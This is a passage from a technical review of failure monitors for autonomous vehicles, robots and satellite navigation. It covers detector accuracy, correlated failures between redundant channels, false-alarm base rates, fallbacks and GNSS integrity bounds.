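Farid and colleagues tested their failure predictor on a real drone and a real robot arm. The drone had to fly between obstacles, which the researchers placed either at random or deliberately out of its sight behind other obstacles. The arm had to pick up mugs, using three control policies of different quality. The guarantee limits the total error rate, which counts both missed failures and false alarms:

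| Trial | Promised limit | Observed error rate | Failures | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 12.8% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 2 | 0 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 9 | 0 |
| Arm, best policy | 8.7% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 4 | 0 |
| Arm, middle policy | 13.0% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 7 | 1 |
| Arm, worst policy | 14.2% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 12 | 1 |

In one row, the observed error rate is slightly above the limit. There were four errors in 30 trials, while a 13 percent error rate would produce 3.9 on average. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to the long-run average.

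The drone and arm trials are too small to confirm the limits. The predictor missed none of the drone's 11 failures and two of the arm's 23. If the failures were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24 percent for the drone and about 25 percent for the arm, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers checked their separate guarantees for misses and false alarms only in simulation, where they had thousands of test environments.

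Farid and colleagues trained the predictors and calculated the limits entirely in simulation, so the guarantee doesn't cover tests on real hardware. They made the drone simulation more realistic by using recordings of the real drone's movements. In new simulated environments, the error rates were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points below the limits.

The drone trials didn't test perception, however, because the drone didn't use a real camera. A motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer generated the depth images that a camera on the drone would have taken. Dirt, glare and other sensor problems therefore could not occur. The drone crashed because its policy chose a path without knowing what was behind the nearest obstacle. The arm did use a real camera, but a failed grasp could result from either a wrong estimate of the mug's position or a badly planned movement, and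 the trials didn't separate the two.

In driving and grasping tests by Luo and colleagues, miss rates stayed within the promised limits with only tens of failures for calibration. However, shuffling the driving data had made the test conditions match those of calibration. No driver received a warning, and the researchers leave open whether warnings would change how drivers behave. The driving failures also weren't simply perception faults, because the system forecast other road users' movements, and a forecast can be wrong even if the car has detected everyone correctly.

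In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches the robot and labels its behaviour as safe or unsafe. The warning system compares new situations with the closest labelled ones, and conformal calibration guarantees that it flags a chosen share of future policy errors. An alert can switch the robot to a backup mode. The guarantee covers only errors made by the policy that the person watched, so a changed policy would need new labels.

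### Detectors for learned robot policies

Many recent robots produce no list of obstacles or objects for a monitor to check. A single neural network, called the policy, turns camera images directly into movements, and researchers record only whether the robot completed its task. If a cloth slips out of the gripper, the network may have misjudged the cloth's position, or it may have perceived everything correctly and gripped too loosely. The error rates of failure detectors for these robots therefore measure how well they detect failed tasks, not perception faults.

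FAIL-Detect, described in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them, which avoids having to collect examples of every possible failure. In simulation, its best balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 50 percent. A detector that missed 24 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 24 percent of successful runs would score 76 percent. FAIL-Detect's guarantee covers only false alarms, so there is no guaranteed miss rate to compare with this score.

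SAFE, also from 2025, learns from both successful and failed runs, using the policy's internal activity rather than the camera images. Its guarantee, too, limits only the chance of a false alarm during a successful run.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches with their own detector, which has two parts. One estimates from the current camera image whether the task is going wrong. The other predicts the result of the robot's next movements and estimates the risk before the robot makes them. ReAP raises an alarm if either estimate crosses its threshold. The table shows the balanced accuracy for four policies in simulation, averaged over five alarm settings. The FAIL-Detect column is for logpZO, one of the scores from that work, and RND is another measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

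| Policy | FAIL-Detect | RND | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53% | 72% | 69% | 77% |
| π0 | 86% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| Fast-WAM | 56% | 59% | 56% | 78% |

FAIL-Detect and RND both measure unfamiliarity, and they did well on π0 but little better than guessing on Fast-WAM. Unfamiliarity predicted failure for some policies and not for others, which supports Guérin and colleagues' warning. But SAFE, which learned from examples of failure, also did badly on Fast-WAM, so training on them doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that FAIL-Detect's score was almost perfect on one simulated task and poor on another, in which the robot sorted blocks.

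The comparison may understate SAFE's accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained it with labels that rise gradually during a failed run, as they did for ReAP. When they used SAFE's original labels, which mark the whole run as a failure, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA rose from 69 to 80 percent, above ReAP's. But its alarms then came much later, and earlier alarms score higher on the researchers' main measure.

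Early alarms can be misleading too. If a run ends in failure, an alarm counts as correct even if nothing had gone wrong when the monitor raised it. One older method caught 99 percent of π0's failures and raised its alarms early, but its balanced accuracy was only 53 percent, which means it also raised an alarm in about 93 percent of successful runs.

ReAP has no formal guarantee, but each of its two parts has a target false alarm rate. With both targets set at 15 percent, the combined rate should be at most 30 percent. In one set of tests on OpenVLA, ReAP raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28 percent) and missed 13 of 75 failures (17 percent). On π0, it raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successful runs (3 percent) and missed 9 of 60 failures (15 percent). Both miss rates are far above the 1 or 5 percent that engineers might want for a car.

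On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71 percent for folding cloth, 90 percent for stacking plates and 80 percent for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. If the policies failed as often in these runs as they did overall, the tests included about 16, 10 and 20 failures, respectively. With only about ten failures in the plate task, catching one more or one fewer changes the score by about five points. SAFE scored 89 percent on that task, so the data can't show which detector is better on it.

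These tests used the same robot, policies and tasks as the calibration. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the conditions in simulation. On three tasks left out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was 68 percent, even after they reset its thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. It also scored 68 percent on OpenVLA when they trained and calibrated it on π0, compared with 77 percent for a detector trained on OpenVLA itself.

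### Faults made for the experiment

In all of these trials, the researchers influenced how often failures occurred by designing difficult traffic scenes, hiding obstacles from the drone or using policies that failed in a large share of runs. This is a sensible way to collect failures quickly, but the results can't show how common failures are in ordinary use. Influencing the failure rate also affects how trustworthy the alarms appear.

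In the Apollo test samples, about 7 percent of the output fault states were active, and 85 percent of the faults that the factor graph reported were real. If only 0.1 percent of those states were active on an ordinary road, and the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 7 percent of the reported faults would be real.

The miss rate might not stay the same either, because the rare failures of a good system may look different from the frequent failures of a poor one. Collecting rare failures is slow. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would need about 34,000 runs to produce as many failures as Farid and colleagues observed in 120. That many runs is feasible in a simulator, but simulated rain and fog affect each sensor only in the ways the programmers thought to include.

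Most of the trials also left out the fallback. The simulated car hit the deer despite the alarm, and ReAP's alarms had no effect on the robot's movements. The drone, however, stopped and landed whenever the predictor warned of a crash. The researchers then repeated the flight without the predictor to check whether the drone would have crashed. Of its 14 emergency stops, 11 were justified and three were needless. A needless landing does little harm in a laboratory, but a car that stops without reason in fast traffic may be hit from behind.

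## Whether a monitor fails together with the system it watches

A monitor protects a car only if it catches the errors that the car's own perception system makes in traffic. A low miss rate in an experiment doesn't show that it will, because on the road the monitor may fail in the same situations as the perception system.

### The rate of unhandled faults

If the car responds safely to every alarm, then

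rate of unhandled faults = fault rate × P(no alarm | fault).

The formula works only if both factors describe the same faults. Engineers may have measured the miss rate on other faults, such as ones they created in a simulator or ones from an earlier version of the software. Suppose that over some period a perception system has 900 easy faults, such as frozen images, and 100 hard ones, such as pedestrians who barely show up on any sensor. The monitor misses 1 percent of the easy faults and half of the hard ones. A software update then removes nine tenths of the easy faults:

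| Software | Easy faults | Hard faults | Missed faults | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 100 | 59 | 5.9% |
| Updated | 90 | 100 | 51 | 27% |

The update removed 81 percent of all faults but only 14 percent of those the monitor misses, so the unchanged monitor's miss rate is now more than four times higher. An engineer who combined the new fault rate with the old miss rate would expect 11 missed faults, when there were actually 51.

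### How much a small overlap matters

Suppose a car has two channels that look for pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The channels could be a perception system and its monitor, or two separate perception systems. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If each channel misses 5 percent of the pedestrians that the other misses, both miss the same pedestrian once in 200,000 cases, which is 500 times as often.

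Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the example, ρ is 0.05 and the first term is 500 times larger than the second. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable and ρ stays the same, joint failures become only ten times rarer, not a hundred times.

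Failures can be correlated even if neither channel affects the other, because some scenes are harder for both. Suppose 1 percent of scenes are hard. Each channel fails in 1 percent of the hard scenes and never in the easy ones, and within any one scene the two fail independently. Each channel fails once in 10,000 scenes on average, but both fail together once in a million, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all scenes.

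Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe earlier models that express this as

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of the two channels' difficulty.

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The case for combining sensors therefore depends on whether different scenes are hard for each.

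### Programs by different authors

The best-known experiment on shared failures involved ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They ran every program on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

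The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. One program from California failed all 323 of the tests that one from Virginia failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these errors. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program.

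The same data show that a second program helps a great deal. An average program failed about 700 tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many as if the programs had failed independently, but only about 2 percent of a single program's failures. The count also includes tests on which the two programs gave different wrong answers, and comparing their answers would catch some of those.

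Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and the programs they tested were small, with at most 1,004 lines. But it is no safer to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the reliability levels life-critical systems require.

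Cost used to limit this kind of work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 different students.

### Neural networks and sensors

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated between small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters. When two networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71. Using different architectures and starting weights barely changed it. Training on separate images reduced it only to 0.58. These separately trained networks each misread about 10 percent of the letters, so at that correlation, when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 percent of the time.

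The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated on the letters where both were most confident. The correlation there was close to 1, so the second network offered almost no protection against the first one's confident mistakes, the kind that would worry a safety engineer most. Some of these letters may have been mislabeled.

The researchers also trained networks with a penalty for shared errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. All these networks were simple and made far more errors than a car's detectors should, so the exact correlations don't carry over to cars.

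There is less evidence about real sensors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed the literature on camera, lidar and radar faults and found that most studies examine one sensor or one condition at a time, with only marginal attention to combined faults. They released a toolkit that adds 94 types of simulated fault to recorded sensor data, alone or in combination. Researchers can use it to test how a monitor responds when two sensors degrade together, but not to estimate how often sensors do so on the road.

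The physics suggests that some pairs of sensors are more independent than others. Fog and rain degrade camera images and weaken or scatter lidar pulses. Radar works well in bad weather and darkness, but its signals can bounce off surfaces and produce detections of objects that aren't there. A camera and a radar should therefore share fewer weather-related misses than a camera and a lidar. In the Apollo simulation, the camera and lidar modules both missed the deer.

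### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

The most ambitious argument for redundancy comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from a target of one dangerous perception mistake per billion hours. The paper points out that checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or 3.3 million cars driving for a year. It instead proposes using three subsystems based on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

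The argument doesn't require full independence. It assumes that for some constant c, two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would by chance:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(one fails) × P(the other fails).

There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, missing a danger and reporting one that doesn't exist. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 6cp². When c is small, about 100,000 hours of data per subsystem would be enough, instead of a billion. Engineers can collect that much and replay the recordings after each major software update.

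Mobileye has since built one test car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and plans to combine the two systems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validation would take tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that merges its sensor data first. Mobileye also states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which amounts to setting c to 1.

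Separate subsystems have an advantage over merging sensor data early. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that sensors feeding a single model of the surroundings aren't independent subsystems, even though their views may overlap. If the merged model is wrong, there is no second model to check it against.

How much driving the approach saves depends on c. The table shows roughly how many hours one subsystem averages per mistake of a given kind if the combined system just meets the target. Demonstrating such a rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three times as long.

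| Assumption | Hours per mistake |
|---|---|
| No redundancy | 1 billion |
| Mistakes are independent (c = 1) | 77,000 |
| c stays at 500 however good the subsystems are | 1.7 million |
| 5 percent of mistakes are shared however good the subsystems are | 300 million |

If c stays at 500, redundancy reduces the burden by a factor of almost 600. But if the shared fraction stays at 5 percent, c grows as the subsystems improve, and redundancy reduces the burden only by a factor of about three. The software update in the earlier example could have this effect, because engineers remove the easy faults first and the hard ones that remain are more likely to affect both subsystems.

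The 2017 paper defends its premise with physical reasoning rather than measurements. Metal objects can confuse a radar but not a camera, and bad weather affects a camera more than a radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, but the paper argues that they make different kinds of mistake, because the camera will miss objects while the lidar reports objects that aren't there. This is plausible for some fog, but fog also weakens lidar signals, so a lidar may miss objects too. The argument also leaves out causes of shared failure other than weather, such as a strange object missing from every subsystem's training data.

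Testing the premise that channels fail independently takes as much data as testing the whole system. For the two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 pedestrians that the first channel missed and the second detected, with none missed by both, to show that the first channel's misses make the second no more likely to miss. Finding that many would take 300 million cases, the same number needed to show directly that the pair misses only one in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different calculation.

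A weaker claim requires far less data. If one channel catches all of 59 pedestrians that the other missed, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than 5 percent of the pedestrians the other misses. Finding 59 misses takes about 590,000 cases, and the result supports a joint miss rate of roughly one in 200,000, which is 20 times lower than either channel's alone.

### A second channel that may be perfect

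Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, in which case it never fails. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the system has to act, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Either channel can make the system safe. The proof has three steps:

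1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever the present situation. A failure of A may mean that the situation is a hard one, but given p_A and p_B, it doesn't change the probability that B has a fault.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

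Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and both channels could share a flaw, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes. With C at one in 100,000, p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. If better channels brought p_A × p_B down to one in 100 million, the bound would still be about one in 100,000, because C would not change.

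They apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches a complex system:

rate of unhandled failures ≤ M + F × p_B,

where F is the failure rate of the complex system and M is the rate of failures from anything it shares with the monitor, such as sensors. Suppose a perception system has one dangerous fault per 1,000 hours, its monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and 5 percent of the faults come from shared sensors. The faults from shared sensors contribute 50 per million hours, and all the others only about one. Verifying the monitor's code more thoroughly would hardly reduce the total.

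A perception monitor can also miss failures even if its program is perfect. Engineers might prove that the program raises an alarm whenever the camera and lidar lists differ, but the lists also match when both omit the same pedestrian. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge this limit. How well a monitored property matches the event that matters varies between situations, so the match has a reliability and can't be called perfect. The argument fits a simple check better, such as whether the car could stop within the distance its sensors cover, provided that distance is right.

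### Why most alarms can be false

Rarer faults on an ordinary road could make most of the Apollo monitor's alarms false, and a much better monitor has the same problem. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a fault, and the monitor catches 99 percent of faults and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In 100,000 frames, it raises about one true alarm and 100 false ones:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%.

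At ten frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Catching the remaining 1 percent of faults would make almost no difference. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 frames.

Engineers could add a second monitor of the same quality and respond only when both raise an alarm. If their false alarms were independent, about 90 percent of the joint alarms would be real. If the correlation between their false alarms were 0.05, only about 16 percent would be. Requiring both alarms could also raise the miss rate to as much as 2 percent.

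False alarms can also cluster in situations where they do the most harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as its designers had specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

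Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored the device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms.

### What the fallback requires of the monitor

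When an alarm has a 1 percent chance of indicating a real fault, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a needless fallback does less than about a hundredth of the harm that a timely one prevents. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition when an emergency stop on a motorway does not. A car could therefore slow slightly at a low alarm threshold and stop only at a higher one.

The fallback can fail as well, which adds a term to the formula:

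rate of unhandled faults = fault rate × (miss rate + share of faults caught × P(fallback fails | fault caught)).

If the monitor misses 1 percent of faults and the fallback fails in 2 percent of the rest, about 3 percent of faults go unhandled. Reducing the miss rate to 0.1 percent only lowers the total to 2.1 percent. The fallback's failure rate also has to be measured in cases where the monitor has caught a fault. A car that pulls over needs to find a clear place to stop, which is harder if the fault has affected the sensors it uses to look for one. A second subsystem that can drive by itself, as in Mobileye's design, would help even if the two subsystems are not fully independent.

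*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive from proactive planning. A reactive planner switches to a fallback after the car has detected a problem, so its safety depends on reliable detection. A proactive planner keeps a safe option open while a problem is still uncertain, as a driver gets ready to brake before a partly hidden crosswalk. The review found that planners mostly handle internal faults reactively, and that methods for inputs unlike the training data rely heavily on tests instead of formal guarantees.

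Keeping a safe option open can make the monitor's task much easier. In the earlier example of a missed pedestrian 50 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 metres per second had 20 frames to raise an alarm, and its monitor caught only 17 percent of such faults in time. At 8 metres per second, the car needs only about 5 metres to stop, which gives the monitor about 55 frames. With the same false alarm rate per check, it catches about 98 percent if the frames are independent. The car has to slow down before there is any alarm, but it could limit this to places where its view is poor.

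*Monitor and Recover* criticises systems that detect unfamiliar conditions and then stop making decisions. Like Guérin and colleagues, Lin and Lee object that unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so these systems intervene too often. They point to hospitals, where overcautious monitors have caused alarm fatigue and put patients at risk. If nobody is there to take over, a system that stops deciding also leaves the vehicle without guidance. A car in moving traffic can't avoid the decision, because continuing, braking and stopping all have consequences.

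Lin and Lee propose monitoring safety directly and trying to recover from the change in conditions. One of their methods, SuperStAR, corrects an image in several steps, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make it more like the training data. A program trained by trial and error chooses the corrections. In tests on image classifiers, this restored part of the accuracy lost to bad weather and image damage. But SuperStAR can't restore what the sensor never recorded. If fog has hidden a pedestrian completely, the corrected image may look familiar and still show an empty road. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images would then not raise an alarm.

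## Satellite navigation: a deployed monitor with a stated risk bound

Aircraft have used a runtime monitor with a numerical risk limit for decades. It checks the position that a satellite receiver calculates, a much narrower task than checking a description of a whole road scene. The receiver has no record of the aircraft's true position to compare against, so it can't measure its own error. Instead, the monitor calculates how large an error could go undetected.

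### Risk, limits and protection levels

EGNOS is a European service that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the main terms.

- The alert limit is the largest position error that a flight procedure tolerates without a warning.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay before the warning.
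- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot gets no warning within the time to alert.
- The protection level is a bound on the current position error, which the receiver keeps recalculating. The error may exceed it only with a very small probability, which follows from the permitted integrity risk.

The receiver declares the service unavailable if the protection level is larger than the alert limit, even if the actual error is tiny. The dangerous case is when the actual error is above the alert limit while the protection level is below it.

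One procedure, LPV-200, lets pilots descend on satellite guidance to 200 feet before they have to see the runway. The international requirements are:

| Quantity | Requirement for LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Integrity risk | At most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 metres |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 metres |
| Unexpected loss of service | At most 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
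| Availability | At least 99 percent, and up to 99.999 percent where needed |

EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the requirement for unexpected losses of service. Even in the core of its coverage area, the stated bound on the probability of such a loss is 100 in a million per 15 seconds. Authorities can still approve approaches if they take precautions against interruptions.

Integrity risk combines how often faults occur with how often the monitor misses them. Copple (2026), in *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS*, a report for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, splits the limit for a simpler type of approach as follows:

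10⁻⁷ per hour = 10⁻⁴ faults per hour × a miss rate of 0.001.

The monitor can miss one fault in 1,000 and still meet the risk limit because faults are rare. If a perception system had one dangerous fault per hour, its monitor could miss only one in ten million to meet the same limit.

### How a receiver checks itself

The monitoring method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Each satellite signal gives the receiver a range, which is its measured distance from that satellite. The receiver needs four ranges to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so a fifth makes a check possible. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, describe a common version:

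1. The receiver finds the position that best fits all the ranges.
2. It calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the measured ranges and those the estimated position implies. It combines them into one number, the residual norm, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. It raises an alarm if the norm exceeds a threshold. Ordinary errors are assumed to follow a bell curve, so engineers can calculate the threshold that gives the permitted false alarm rate.
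4. For each fault on a list, it calculates the largest position error that the fault could cause without being likely enough to trigger the alarm. The protection level is the largest of these errors plus an allowance for ordinary noise.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose m equally good sensors measure the distance to a wall, and the estimate is their average. If one sensor reads b too high, the average moves by b/m. The faulty sensor's residual is b − b/m, and each of the others has a residual of −b/m, so

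residual norm = √((b − b/m)² + (m − 1)(b/m)²) = b√((m − 1)/m).

An error of 10 metres in one of five sensors moves the average by 2 metres and produces a residual norm of 8.9 metres.

Suppose each sensor's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Copple's calculations for GPS use a false alarm probability of one in 100,000 and a miss probability of one in 1,000. For the five sensors, these values give a threshold of 5.3 metres. The monitor misses a 9.2-metre bias in one sensor one time in 1,000, and that bias moves the average by 1.8 metres. It misses larger biases less often, and smaller ones move the average less.

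Ordinary noise has a one in ten million chance of moving the average by more than 2.4 metres. The protection level is therefore 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 metres. If one sensor is faulty, the chance of an undetected error larger than this is at most one in 1,000.

The bound gets worse if several sensors have the same bias:

| Sensors biased by b | Shift of the average | Residual norm | Shift that the monitor misses once in 1,000 times |
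|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2b | 0.89b | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 0.4b | 1.10b | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 0.6b | 1.10b | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 0.8b | 0.89b | 7.3 m |
| 5 | b | 0 | No limit |

If four of five sensors share the same bias, the residual norm is the same as if only one had it. The monitor can detect that something is wrong, but a search for the odd one out would pick the only healthy sensor. If all five share the bias, it produces no residual, so no threshold can detect it.

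If a fault changes the measurements exactly as a change of position would, it shifts the position estimate without being detected. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that without restrictions on the possible faults, the protection level would be infinite. RAIM therefore needs a list of possible faults, much as Carlone's estimation contracts need a majority of sound measurements.

### What makes the bound credible

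*Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) explains where the fault probabilities come from. ARAIM is an advanced version of RAIM that uses several satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. A satellite counts as faulty when its ranging error, measured at the place on Earth where it is largest, exceeds a fixed multiple of the accuracy figure the satellite broadcasts. Anyone with the data can therefore agree on whether there was a fault.

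Some faults affect a single satellite, while others affect several through a common cause, such as wrong data from a ground station. For single-satellite faults, the GPS operators specify a rate of 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour. At that rate, 31 satellites would have about 2.7 faults a year.

This figure can be checked against GPS records. *ARAIM PAN Report #10*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found no GPS faults from April to June 2022. That is weak evidence on its own, because the specified rate predicts only 0.7 faults in a quarter. But the FAA has GPS data going back to January 2008, and the specified rate would have produced about 42 faults by June 2023, so a true rate several times higher would have been obvious.

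The figure for common-cause faults is much harder to check. The FAA uses a probability of 10⁻⁸ and an average fault duration of one hour, or roughly one such fault in 11,000 years, so the figure has to rest on engineering arguments about how the system could fail. For horizontal guidance, Walter and colleagues accept a probability of zero for GPS because regulators have certified RAIM on that assumption for over 20 years. They reject that assumption for vertical guidance, where misleading information is more dangerous.

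The models for ordinary errors are deliberately pessimistic. Engineers widen the bell curve and shift it in both directions until it covers the errors they have observed, with a margin for limited data. This makes the service less available. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) found that Galileo's occasional large errors pushed the vertical protection level above 60 metres, compared with a limit of 35 metres. A less pessimistic method kept it below 40 metres.

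Walter and colleagues want aviation authorities to keep checking the satellites after approval and to raise the assumed fault rates if necessary, but never to set them below the operators' own figures. In the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, European and American experts expect that new satellite systems may start with higher assumed rates, which fall as the systems mature.

### The operational record

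EGNOS and its American counterpart, WAAS, supplement the receiver's own checks with ground stations. The stations' exact positions are known, so they can measure satellite errors directly.

According to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), WAAS has produced no hazardously misleading information since it became available to the public in August 2000. The FAA counts information as hazardously misleading when the position error exceeds the protection level and WAAS doesn't correct this within 6.2 seconds. From October to December 2025, the FAA compared errors with protection levels at 41 sites. At the site with the smallest margin, Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, the protection level was almost three times the largest error.

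Even this record is too short to confirm by itself that WAAS meets the required risk. Since August 2000, one site could have observed about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds, the length of an approach. If those periods were independent and none contained an event, the rule of three would put the risk below about 5.6 in 10 million with 95 percent confidence. That bound is nearly three times the limit for LPV-200. Adding sites does not increase the evidence proportionally, because they receive many of the same signals. The case for WAAS therefore depends on the fault model as well as the record.

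Copple's data for GPS without such a service cover three months, from April to June 2026. The largest horizontal error was under 8 metres, against an alert limit of 556 metres. Copple concludes that GPS met the integrity requirement, which allows one failure per 10,000 hours before the receiver's own check is applied. But 2,160 hours without a failure show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about one failure per 720 hours.

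WAAS kept its errors within bounds partly by being unavailable at times. Solar storms disturb the upper atmosphere and make signal delays harder to predict, so WAAS raises its error bounds, which can make the service unavailable. In Barrow, Alaska, LPV-200 was available 98.93 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. When it is unavailable, pilots can use other instruments or abandon the approach, but a car in traffic may have no equally safe alternative.

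### Interference and spoofing

Some dangers, such as local interference, don't come from the satellites. Copple's receiver in Nottingham lost signals for two to five seconds on April 21, April 22 and May 12, 2026, and he attributes all three outages to local interference. The list of satellite faults didn't cover these events, but they were easy to notice because the receiver no longer had enough satellites for a reliable position.

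Spoofing, the transmission of forged satellite signals, can be harder to detect. If an attacker forges all the signals so that they agree on a false position, the residuals stay small, as in the last row of the table for five sensors. The protection level may then look safe even when the calculated position is wrong by kilometres.

Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* calls jamming and spoofing a significant concern over the last decade. Websites now use the position reports that aircraft broadcast to map suspected attacks within a day or two. Attackers could also forge the correction messages that aircraft rely on for their most demanding approaches.

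The European Union lists jamming and spoofing among the limitations of EGNOS but states that they do not compromise integrity. That is reasonable when interference blocks the signals, but it doesn't follow when forged signals agree with one another. The clean record of WAAS is no evidence against this danger either, because it comes from fixed ground sites and wouldn't include an aircraft spoofed elsewhere.

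Walter and colleagues discuss an accidental version of the same problem. Satellite operators need to know the Earth's exact orientation to convert orbits into positions on the ground. If they all used the same wrong value, the ranges would still agree, so the aircraft couldn't detect the error. Walter and colleagues consider this risk negligible because each operator gets the value from a separate source and the satellites don't all receive updates at once. The onboard monitor cannot check this argument about dependence between channels.

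### From satellites to robots

Researchers have tried to calculate protection levels for robots that locate themselves with cameras or lidar. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) adapted RAIM to drones. On recorded flights, its bounds were more reliable than the usual three-standard-deviation bounds, but they didn't account for errors in the map. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) aimed to bound the position error of a vehicle that locates itself by comparing camera images with a lidar map.

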